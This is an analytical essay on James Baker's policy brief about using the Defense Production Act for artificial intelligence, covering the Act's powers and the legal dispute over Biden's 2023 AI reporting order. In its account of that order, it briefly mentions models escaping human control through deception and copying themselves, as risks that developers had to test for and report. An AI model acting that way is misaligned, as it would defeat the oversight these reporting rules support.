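# James Baker's "A DPA for the 21st Century": the Defense Production Act and AI

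## What the Defense Production Act does and why Baker turned to it

James E. Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* is a policy brief about the Defense Production Act of 1950, the main US law that lets a president direct and finance private industry for the national defense. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the brief in April 2021. Baker's central claim is that the Act already gives the president substantial power over artificial intelligence, including the chips, data and computing capacity it depends on. He also thinks parts of the law are too unclear to rely on in an emergency, and he wants Congress to clarify them beforehand.

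Baker came to the subject as a government lawyer. He had been a Marine infantry officer, a State Department attorney, legal adviser to the National Security Council, and then chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which hears appeals from courts-martial. By 2021 he was teaching law at Syracuse University. Much of the brief deals with questions a White House lawyer might have to answer quickly.

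### A Korean War statute

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. On July 19, President Truman asked Congress for money and powers to mobilize, and he signed the Act on September 8. Congress modeled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, under which the Roosevelt administration had run the wartime economy. According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history written for the US Army War College, Truman turned to the full powers only after China entered the war in late November.

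The original Act had seven parts, or titles. Congress let four lapse in 1953 and formally repealed them in 2009. Those four covered requisitioning property, controlling wages and prices, settling labor disputes, and controlling consumer and real estate credit. The government can therefore no longer use the Act to requisition a company's equipment, although the law still has a reputation as a "commandeering" statute. Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

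Every major power in these titles depends on a link to "national defense", a term Congress has greatly broadened since 1950. Neenan and Nicastro (2023) compare the original and current definitions in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. The term originally meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other departments substantially concerned with defense. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The same law can therefore serve a missile program and a hurricane response. The definition does not mention AI. A military program that uses AI fits it easily, but it is less clear whether purely commercial AI does, and Baker expects companies to litigate that question.

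Most of the Act expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Baker describes this sunset clause as a five-year term dating from 1950, but Bell's history shows that the original law required renewal every year. By 2023 Congress had reauthorized the Act 53 times, often with short-term extensions. It once let the law lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and then backdated the renewal. A few provisions are permanent, including the liability shield in section 707 and the rules on voluntary agreements in section 708. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill to extend the rest, which were then due to expire on September 30, 2026.

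### Title I: moving an order to the front of the queue

Title I lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of all others. It also includes the allocation authority, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities.

The government uses its priority power under a routine set of rules. Suppose the Defense Department wants two hundred servers fitted with AI chips for a program that analyzes satellite images. It places the order with a server maker in Texas that is already building similar machines for a cloud company.

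The Pentagon's order has priority only if it includes a rating, a required delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement certifying that the order is rated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, says in its guidance, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), that a supplier must treat an order missing any of these elements as an ordinary order.

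An order can carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. DO is the common one. DX marks the highest urgency, needs the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and goes to only a few programs. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated commercial orders. If a supplier cannot meet all its orders with the same rating on time, it gives preference to the one with the earliest required delivery date.

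If the order for the servers carries a DO rating, the server maker has fifteen working days to accept or reject it in writing; for a DX order it would have ten. In general it must accept, even from a new customer. The regulation, reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, allows only a few exceptions. A company that cannot meet the delivery date must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but a backlog of commercial work does not justify rejecting the order. It may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and BIS says it cannot compel companies to make products outside their range. However, Commerce can override these exceptions, because the regulation allows them "unless otherwise directed".

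The server maker may not charge the government more than it would charge for a comparable commercial order, though it can pass on the extra cost of meeting the delivery date. The cloud company has to wait only if the server maker cannot deliver to both customers on time. In that case, the government's order comes first, even if the server maker has to divert machines that are half built or ready to ship. The cloud company cannot recover damages from the server maker for the delay.

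The server maker must also pass the rating down to its suppliers. To buy AI chips, it must send its chip supplier a DO-rated order with the same four elements. The chip supplier has to put that order ahead of its commercial customers' orders and rate its own orders for the parts it needs. The eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* (2024), the government's online edition of the rule, gives a similar example, in which a company with a rated order for a navigation system must use the same rating to buy the semiconductors. Small purchases, below a threshold of at least $125,000, can go without a rating if they will arrive in time anyway. If the chip supplier already holds a DX order that would take all its output for the month, it must fill that one first and offer the server maker the next available date.

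A rating binds every company located in the United States, including foreign-owned ones, but it has no legal force abroad. A Taiwanese foundry that makes chips for an American designer doesn't have to honor it, even though the designer does. In 2024, BIS listed seventeen countries besides Canada where American buyers could ask the US government for help obtaining goods. The list included South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan. The lack of legal force abroad limits what Title I can do for AI hardware, given the American reliance on Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers that worries Baker.

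Rated orders are routine. Baker reports that the Defense Department places about 300,000 a year, and Neenan and Nicastro add that the department includes a rating as a standard clause in virtually every eligible contract. Other agencies have used ratings for flood protection in Louisiana, disaster relief in Puerto Rico and, in 2001, natural gas supplies during California's energy crisis.

The statute's allocation authority, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in that market. Baker believed that presidents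 had hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from a standing arrangement to borrow civilian aircraft. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* (Cecire, 2025) also counts the redirection of protective equipment during the pandemic as a use of the power. Even on Cecire's account, the power has been used too little to show clearly what "conditions" a president may attach.

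### Title III: paying for new capacity

A priority rating helps the government only when somebody already makes the thing it wants. Title III is for shortages that putting government orders first cannot fix. Sections 301 and 302 allow the government to guarantee a private loan or lend directly. Section 303 allows it to buy goods, commit in advance to buy them, pay subsidies, or install equipment in a private factory. An advance commitment is useful when a company would build a plant if it were sure of a customer.

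The president must make findings first. For section 303, he must make them in writing and cannot delegate them. He must find that the resource is essential to the national defense, that US industry cannot supply it in reasonable time without help, and that the chosen measure is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. Loans have their own tests, including a reasonable assurance of repayment. As Neenan and Nicastro described the law in 2023, section 303 spending above $50 million on a single shortfall also needed an act of Congress. A president can waive many of these requirements in a national emergency, as Trump did in March 2020.

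Title III was a small program for most of its recent history. Baker found 28 publicly listed projects in 2017, on subjects such as batteries, nanotechnology and rocket motors. In fiscal year 2019, Congress put $53.6 million into the fund that pays for such projects. The next year it put in more than $1 billion, and nearly all of the increase was for COVID-19.

### Title VII and the chain of delegation

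Title VII holds the definitions and a collection of separate powers, five of which matter here:

- Section 705 lets the government obtain information from any person, by subpoena if necessary, and BIS uses it to survey industries in what it calls industrial base assessments.
- Section 707 protects a company from damages or penalties for anything it does to comply with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.
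- Section 708 lets competing companies cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement, with a defense against antitrust claims.
- Section 710 lets the president bring in people of outstanding ability without pay and keep a trained reserve of executives for emergencies.
- Section 721 is the legal basis of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign acquisitions of American companies for security risks.

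The statute gives nearly all these powers to the president, but in practice officials exercise them under Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed on March 16, 2012. The order divides the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Agriculture has food, for instance, and Commerce has most industrial goods, which would include the servers and chips in the example above. Commerce has authorized the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the General Services Administration to place rated orders themselves.

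The order also adds a check that the statute lacks. Before anyone can use a Title I power for a program, one of three secretaries must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The secretary of defense decides for military programs and space, the secretary of energy for energy, and the secretary of homeland security for everything else. Obama gave the section 705 power to Commerce, and most of the Title III powers to the heads of agencies that buy for the national defense. Any later president can change these arrangements by issuing a new order.

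### COVID-19 and the lesson Baker drew

On March 18, 2020, Trump gave the secretary of health and human services the Title I powers over medical resources, and nine days later he extended the Title III powers to the health and homeland security departments for the pandemic. In April he invoked the Act over ventilators and 3M's N95 masks. Baker cites a July CNN report that found the administration had used the Act only sparingly while health workers were short of masks and gowns. Later in the year, the administration used priority ratings eighteen times to steer raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments, and it paid for more production of supplies such as testing swabs. But in Baker's view it never used the law fully, strategically or openly.

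Baker thought Biden had done better. As a candidate, Biden had promised to make full use of the Act. His administration prioritized supply contracts so that Merck could help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and it used Title III money for factories to produce tests and medical gloves. Baker credits the preparation as much as the measures. In what he calls "friendly" use of the Act, companies had heard for months that the orders were coming, and officials worked out with them what the country needed.

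The contrast between the two presidents is probably too simple. Baker wrote roughly three months into Biden's term. In 2025, Cecire reported that scholars and practitioners treat Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program that began under Trump, as a defining modern case of the Act's use, and that Titles I and III were instrumental in expanding production. Cecire also found the government's use of the Act during the pandemic inconsistent and unevenly coordinated overall. Still, the narrower point about warning industry in advance does not depend on which president deserves more credit.

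The CSET brief applies the Act to AI, and Baker had already written about both. In 2020, he and Amir Attaran, a professor of law and epidemiology at the University of Ottawa, argued in *From Shortages to Stockpiles* for using the Act to produce a COVID-19 vaccine at scale and build a secure medical supply chain, and drew lessons from the government's failure to use it. Baker's book *The Centaur's Dilemma*, from the Brookings Institution, dealt with national security law and AI. He did not want officials and companies to be arguing over what a 1950 law allows in an emergency, meaning a war or a rival's sudden breakthrough in AI that brings a decisive security advantage.

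## Baker's case for using the Act for AI and rewriting it

Baker thinks some commentators overstate the difficulty of governing AI. They call it ungovernable because it spans so many fields and because so many companies and universities work on it, often in secret. But AI development depends on hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing capacity. A law that lets the government secure enough of these and decide whose needs come first already gives it a way to steer AI, whether or not the law mentions AI.

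This argument has the advantage of not requiring a new agency or an agreed definition of AI. The government has spent seventy years placing rated orders and financing factories, so it knows how to pay for things like servers and chip plants. The argument is weaker for algorithms, which are ideas and code rather than goods.

### What he would use now and what he would hold back

Baker thinks the government could immediately use the Act's incentives, surveys and hiring powers to strengthen the supply of what AI needs. He would reserve the allocation authority for a war or a rival's decisive breakthrough, but he wants officials and companies to agree now on what that authority means.

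His most concrete example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers and is made by a single Dutch company. The government could use section 705 to look for American companies capable of building such machines, then use Title III to finance production and guarantee the purchase of a reasonable number. He would use the same incentives for chip factories. The lithography proposal is more ambitious than he makes it sound, because no American company was making these machines and a purchase guarantee would probably have had to support years of development first.

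The government could also use Title III to guarantee purchases of labeled data, which are examples that people have tagged to train machine-learning systems. An intelligence agency might need thousands of tagged images that no commercial customer wants, and a promise to buy them would give a company a reason to prepare them. An Air Force office runs the Title III program day to day, and Baker suggests giving the National Security Council or the White House science office a larger role in the program's AI decisions.

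Baker thinks section 710 could bring in AI specialists who would not take a full-time government job or a government salary. The section covers unpaid experts and an emergency pool of executives called the National Defense Executive Reserve. The reserve was active in the 1950s and then fell into disuse, and the Obama administration revived it with little apparent effect.

Baker does not discuss conflicts of interest, a problem with an earlier version of the reserve idea. In the Second World War, "dollar-a-year men" took temporary government posts while staying on their companies' payrolls. According to the Analytic Sciences Corporation's *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study for FEMA, the Senate's main wartime oversight committee consistently criticized the practice. An AI reserve would face the same objection if its members' employers sold models or computing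 to the government.

Section 721, on foreign investment, was already in regular use. The interagency committee that reviews foreign acquisitions received an average of 116 notices a year between 2008 and 2015. By Baker's count, presidents had blocked six deals since 1990, all with some Chinese connection. A 2018 law extended the reviews to critical technologies and to businesses holding sensitive data on US citizens. Baker wants the committee to have AI experts to examine access to data and cloud services, as well as hardware and software. Congress has made Section 721 permanent, as Cecire and Peters (2020) noted in an earlier version of Neenan and Nicastro's study, so it would remain in force if the rest of the Act lapsed.

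Title I has uses both before and during a crisis. As companies turn to chips designed for particular products, the government might prioritize making general-purpose chips so that enough remain for national security. It might also claim priority access to cloud computing. Section 101(c), a separate energy power that requires three presidential findings, could help route electricity to server farms. Officials used that power during California's energy crisis, so this use would have some precedent.

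### How far compulsion goes, and whom it covers

Baker lists twelve issues that he wants officials and Congress to settle in advance. The first is whether a company must accept a new government contract, especially for something it does not ordinarily make. The Act clearly lets the government put its existing contracts first, but he finds it less clear on new ones. During the pandemic, officials worked this out case by case. Ford and General Motors made ventilators in partnership with companies that already knew how to make them. If Congress intends to compel companies to make unfamiliar products, he argues, the statute should say so and deal with the risks. He leaves policymakers to decide whether compelling companies in this way would be a good idea.

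Baker suspects presidents would hesitate to use the allocation authority because its wording is so broad. He asks the executive branch to seek an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and Congress to give guidance on the power's scope. He also wants officials to find out now who would oppose an allocation of electricity, cloud storage or computing capacity, and on what grounds.

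The Act also leaves unclear whether an order can override other laws, such as workplace safety or environmental rules. This question arose in April 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to keep meatpacking plants open. When Congress wants one law to override others, it usually writes that the law applies "notwithstanding" them. The Act has no such general phrase, though a government lawyer might argue that emergency powers override other rules anyway. Baker asks policymakers to consider which AI emergencies, if any, would justify exceptions to other laws, and to amend the Act if they find any that do.

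The Act applies to any "person", including any organized group, which seems to cover universities. But the Commerce Department's survey rules name academic institutions, while its rules for priority orders do not. Baker thinks the Act's definition controls. He still wants clear regulations, because a professor ordered to put government work first might sue over academic freedom.

The main obstacle to recruiting talent is pay. Section 703 lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service system, but the maximum salary in 2019 was about $207,000. A new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company. Congress could allow signing bonuses, as it does for the military and the Public Health Service. It could also raise the limits on temporary exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, in which the home employer keeps paying the salary.

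### Information for the government and the public

Baker considers section 705 clearly written and strong, and thinks surveys could help forecast AI breakthroughs. But he wants a debate about how far officials should inquire into private AI research and what safeguards companies should have. One safeguard would be cybersecurity standards for the survey answers, since a collection of AI companies' research plans would be an obvious target for hackers.

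Baker also wants the government to disclose more. The committee that coordinates use of the Act across agencies already reports to Congress every year, but an annual report is little help in an emergency. He argues that Congress should require faster and more detailed reports on specific contracts and incentives, and hold hearings on why the government did or did not use the Act during the pandemic.

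### Liability, prices and procurement

Baker reads the liability shield in section 707 as protecting a company from customers whose orders it delays. He does not think it covers tort suits, in which injured people seek compensation. If a system the government had ordered contributed to someone's death, the developer could not rely on section 707.

Baker doesn't argue for or against giving companies such protection from liability, only for deciding in advance which national security uses of AI might need it. Doubt about whether companies are protected can be enough to cause delay. A separate law shields makers of pandemic products from liability, but there were signs that some companies held back in 2020 until Congress said expressly that the law covered respirators.

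Baker's reading of section 707 is probably right, though the law is less settled than he suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the section in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), a case about Agent Orange, a defoliant the government ordered under the Act during the Vietnam War. Veterans sued the manufacturers over health problems they blamed on a toxic byproduct, and the companies settled for $180 million. Hercules and a smaller company, Thompson, then asked the government to repay their shares of the settlement and their legal costs.

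Thompson argued that Congress intended section 707 to protect companies from any liability that came from obeying an order. The Court held that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". It can give a company a defense in court, but it does not make the government pay if the company loses or settles. In a footnote, the justices declined to decide how far the immunity reaches.

The Justice Department had urged the Supreme Court to confine section 707 to claims by displaced customers. According to its brief, every court that had considered a reading as broad as Thompson's had rejected it. One federal appeals court, for example, had refused to let Hercules use the section to escape liability under environmental law. The clause's history gives the broader reading some support, however. A 1942 version covered only defaults on contracts and orders, and Congress dropped that limit in 1950.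 A Senate report two years later described protection from liability "under contract or otherwise".

In *Hercules*, the U.S. Supreme Court also noted that other statutes let officials expressly promise indemnity in certain defense contracts. An AI company could ask for such a promise before accepting a risky order, a partial remedy that Baker does not mention. The company might also use the government contractor defense, which protects companies that follow government specifications and warn of hazards they know about. That defense would probably suit a custom-built military system better than a general model the company had designed for itself.

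Baker also asks Congress for pricing rules that would stop the government from underpaying and a sole supplier from demanding too much. The Act does not require companies to accept less than fair market value, but it is unclear how to work out that value in an emergency. He blames the government's general procurement rules for driving away small AI companies, which may decide that a federal contract is not worth the paperwork. As a model, he suggests the foreign investment review, which has deadlines measured in days.

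### Agreements between competitors

In an emergency, the government might want rival cloud companies to divide military workloads among themselves. Normally that could expose them to an antitrust case, but Section 708 offers them protection if they act under an approved voluntary agreement. Baker thinks the section is so confusingly drafted that it deters use. He found no apparent record of its use from 1950 until August 2020, when FEMA sponsored an agreement on pandemic supplies. He asks Congress to study that experience and make sure the section would work for AI.

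The claim about the record is wrong. The Analytic Sciences Corporation counted 77 voluntary agreements that the attorney general approved during the Korean War period. One brought Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed together to build the B-47 bomber, with company representatives working from adjoining offices in Wichita. Another, in use from 1951 to 1953, allocated tanker capacity to military fuel shipments.

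The program was largely inactive by the mid-1960s, but the Maritime Administration still uses section 708. Its *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024) renews an agreement first published in 1997, which now runs until October 2029. In 2022 it also revised its tanker agreement, replacing a 2008 version.

The sealift agreement may be a better model for AI than anything in the brief. Shipping companies commit capacity to the military through contracts negotiated before a crisis, and the government can call on that capacity in stages. In return, the companies get the first chance to carry the Pentagon's peacetime cargo. They can also coordinate their services during an emergency. A similar agreement for data centers would address much of Baker's concern about computing capacity without testing the allocation authority.

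Baker's complaint about complexity is better supported. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the original law let the president grant companies antitrust immunity. In 1975 Congress replaced this with a defense that companies must establish in court by showing that they followed the Act and its regulations, kept to the agreement, and did not act for the purpose of violating antitrust law. Even then, the defense probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws.

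Getting an agreement approved also takes several steps. The president or a delegate must find that conditions exist that may directly threaten the national defense or its preparedness programs. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The Analytic Sciences Corporation judged in 1985 that the government could manage these requirements for a limited number of peacetime agreements, but that Congress would have to change the law if an emergency called for many at once. Agencies seldom start new agreements. Of those that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed in *Defense Production Act* (2025), only FEMA had done so.

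The government has since used section 708 for munitions as well. In a memorandum of June 11, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the president found that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains in the munitions industry might threaten the national defense. He delegated to the secretary of war the authority to arrange voluntary agreements, subject to the attorney general's approval. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, quoted Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible, as saying that suppliers could work together and "essentially collude" on supply problems.

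Cadenazzi had been pushing for the arrangement for nine months. That is slow for a law meant for emergencies, although the statute may not have been the only cause of the delay. The memorandum concerns munitions and does not mention AI, but it is evidence that a president will use section 708 to deal with industrial bottlenecks, which is close to the use Baker had in mind.

### Lawsuits and a new statute

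Baker expects litigation if the government uses the Act beyond its usual defense contractors. He worries that officials will overreach in a crisis and that a lawsuit could expose trade secrets. He names six likely challenges:

- The government is using the Act for something other than national defense.
- It has not followed the statute or the regulations.
- Its action violates the First Amendment right to free speech.
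- Its action violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures.
- Its action violates the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process and requires compensation when the government takes private property.
- The power has lapsed through long disuse, under a doctrine called desuetude.

He does not say which of these arguments would succeed. Disuse looks like a weak argument against priority orders, since the Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of them a year. It looks somewhat stronger against allocation. The list omits the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that powers of vast economic or political significance need clear authorization from Congress. The Court did not adopt that name in a majority opinion until 2022, but the omission matters for anyone using the list today.

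Baker is also of two minds about going to court. At one point he says it would be better to test the law's reach now than during a crisis. Elsewhere he calls amending the statute a better course than litigation, and this second view shapes his conclusion, which makes four recommendations for a new version of the Act:

- It should resolve the twelve issues.
- It should include the lessons of the pandemic about mobilizing industry in time.
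- Congress should use the drafting process to reach an understanding with AI developers as well as traditional defense companies.
- The new law should use the language and values of this century, so that officials are willing to use it and companies and universities are willing to respond.

Baker's plan for a new statute lacks detail. He offers no draft text, and he asks for clarity on new contracts, tort liability and conflicts with other laws without saying what the rules should be. He takes firmer positions on smaller matters, such as emergency reporting and the limits on personnel exchanges. It is understandable that he left the larger questions open, because he wanted companies and Congress to work out the answers together, and a finished draft might have discouraged that.

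But Congress could also make the Act clearer by narrowing it. The House bill to renew the Act, which a committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president who wanted priority access to cloud computing before a rival's breakthrough would first have to declare an emergency. The bill would also make large Title III projects easier by no longer requiring an act of Congress when section 303 spending exceeds the threshold. It would therefore support the incentives Baker wanted the government to use immediately, but restrict the orders it might need later.

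The brief offers much less to people whose main concern is dangerous AI models. Most of its examples are about getting chips, data, electricity or experts to the government sooner. Baker speaks of regulating AI as well as mobilizing it, but proposes no safety tests or limits on releasing models. Of the powers he discusses, Section 705 could most easily serve safety, because officials need to know what companies are building whether they want to speed up the work or restrain it.

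## Whether the Act can make AI developers report to the government

In 2023 President Biden used section 705 of the Act, which Baker discusses as his fourth issue, to make developers report on their most powerful AI models. Critics objected that he was using a law about production to regulate AI.

Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. He can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he thinks it necessary or appropriate to "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The power lasts as long as the Act is in force and for two years afterward.

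Congress also set limits. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish its answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense.

BIS usually does its industrial base assessments at another agency's request. It sends companies an electronic questionnaire on topics such as research, suppliers, customers, finances and data security. Past subjects include rare earth elements, underwater acoustics and the C-17 military transport plane. The surveys used to attract little attention, and BIS received only two comments when it asked the public about its survey rules in 2015.

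Baker found that BIS had last published an assessment of American AI in 1994, though it may have done others confidentially. He thought section 705 might be as important for AI as Title I. But he expected controversy if officials used it on commercial AI and social media companies, many of which had never been part of the defense industry. When President George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 renewal of the Act, he warned that peacetime industry assessments "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of business owners and workers.

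### What the 2023 order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from model developers and from owners of large computing clusters.

The developers' duty applied to any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to do so. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is useful in many contexts and good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do such tasks. The order's examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A developer could not avoid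 the duty by adding safeguards against misuse.

These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

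The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

Individuals as well as companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed.

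Biden's order left the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters were large enough to require reporting, but it set interim thresholds. A model qualified if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster qualified if it had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, sat in a single data center, and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

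A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs do not keep every chip fully busy, and at 40 percent of full speed the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would not be subject to the cluster duty, but at 40 percent of full speed it could still train a reportable model in about 290 days. The biological threshold was far lower, and the larger cluster could reach it in less than 17 minutes at full speed.

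The order probably covered no existing model when Biden signed it. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calculated that the general threshold was about 318 times the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It also cited a report that officials were targeting the next generation of models.

Baker had anticipated the use of section 705 to find out what AI companies were building. But neither section 4.2 nor the later BIS proposal mentions his brief, and there is no known evidence that it influenced the order. He also had not proposed that companies hand over safety test results.

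### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had discussed the plan at a Hoover Institution event. A White House fact sheet openly listed the use of the Act "to compel developers" among the order's early achievements.

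Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies did not yet have a common standard for their safety tests. That made it hard to compare the companies' results. By July, Commerce had still not published details of what it was asking.

In September, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to tell BIS about any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it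 could stop.

BIS kept the general training threshold of 10²⁶ operations but moved biological models to a separate survey. It raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. A developer could therefore no longer avoid reporting by splitting a cluster across several sites linked by fast connections.

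BIS also specified that the cluster calculation should exclude sparsity, a technique that speeds up chips by skipping some calculations involving zeros. Morrison Foerster used a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, which would put the threshold at about 50,000 chips. That speed assumes sparsity, and excluding it roughly doubles the number of chips.

The estimated burden was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that responding would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. The estimate covers only the paperwork, not any delay or loss of secrecy, which a company might consider the larger burden.

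Some commenters wanted BIS to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, recommended more extensive quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips (Chaudhry 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*).

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists it only as a proposal, but the entry is based on a copy from November 2024.

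The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705. BIS had also relied on Obama's 2012 delegation. A later administration could therefore send AI companies a similar survey without new legislation if section 705 were still in force, but it would face the same legal dispute.

### Administering a production law or regulating AI

The dispute is over what counts as "administration" of the Act. Section 705 lets the president demand information that helps him carry out the Act, so it covers safety reports if they help him decide how to supply the national defense. If their real purpose is to supervise a commercial technology, he needs some other authority.

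BIS argued in the proposed rule that the reports would help with supply. Makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could provide advanced models, whether the models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could disable them. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who had them.

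This reasoning works well for reliability and security, since a weapons maker should not install a model that fails unpredictably. It works less well for tests of biological weapons risk, because a model that helped an amateur make a pathogen might still work very well in a satellite. BIS said the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment in countermeasures, which does connect these tests to the Act, but more loosely.

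The fullest defense of the order's legality comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) found two common objections legally dubious: that AI is not a national emergency, and that the Act is about production rather than restriction. Section 705 does not require an emergency. They argued that, at most, the information has to be relevant to national defense, which Congress has defined broadly.

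They also regarded safety testing as part of making a sophisticated product. In 2018, BIS had used section 705 to survey suppliers of the C-17, and more than ten pages of its report covered their spending on physical security and cybersecurity. The example is helpful but limited, because the C-17 is a military aircraft and the survey concerned the security of its manufacturing, not whether a member of the public could misuse the finished product.

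Bullock and colleagues also worried that Biden's aggressive peacetime use of the power might be executive overreach. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

A company could also have objected under the statute's limits, arguing that BIS left the scope of its inquiry open by proposing a list of topics that its questions "may not be limited to". BIS could probably have met this objection by defining each quarterly questionnaire more tightly.

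Writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*. She accepted that section 705 is broadly worded but argued that the word "administration" ties it to the Act's main purpose of making critical goods and services available for defense. Presidents had historically used the Act for tangible needs such as minerals, weapons and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and she thought the reports would mostly help officials design future regulations.

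Part of her argument relies on the wrong section of the order. She says Biden required the reports to deal with problems such as discrimination, job losses and the labeling of AI content. Those aims appear in the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 refers to the availability of safe and reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". Section 705 also does not require a shortage, although other powers in the Act do.

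Her suspicion about the purpose of the reports has better support. When reporting began, Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe "before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to "meet that bar". That sounds more like product regulation than defense supply, and a challenger would surely have quoted it in court.

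Mehra argued that a president could still lawfully use the Act to order AI developers to disclose information with a concrete connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat and a tangible defense need. For example, the president might make companies disclose security vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries could exploit. He might also require developers to train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks, which goes well beyond section 4.2. Much of what Biden demanded about securing weights and testing for cyberattack capabilities could probably pass her test if officials justified it more narrowly.

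The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, objected more broadly. Its *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the order a "backdoor licensing regime" that would make the executive branch a gatekeeper for AI. But section 4.2 did not require companies to get approval, so it would not have stopped a company from releasing a model after reporting alarming test results. The worry that reporting could lead to licensing is more reasonable, because a government would need to know which models existed before it could license them.

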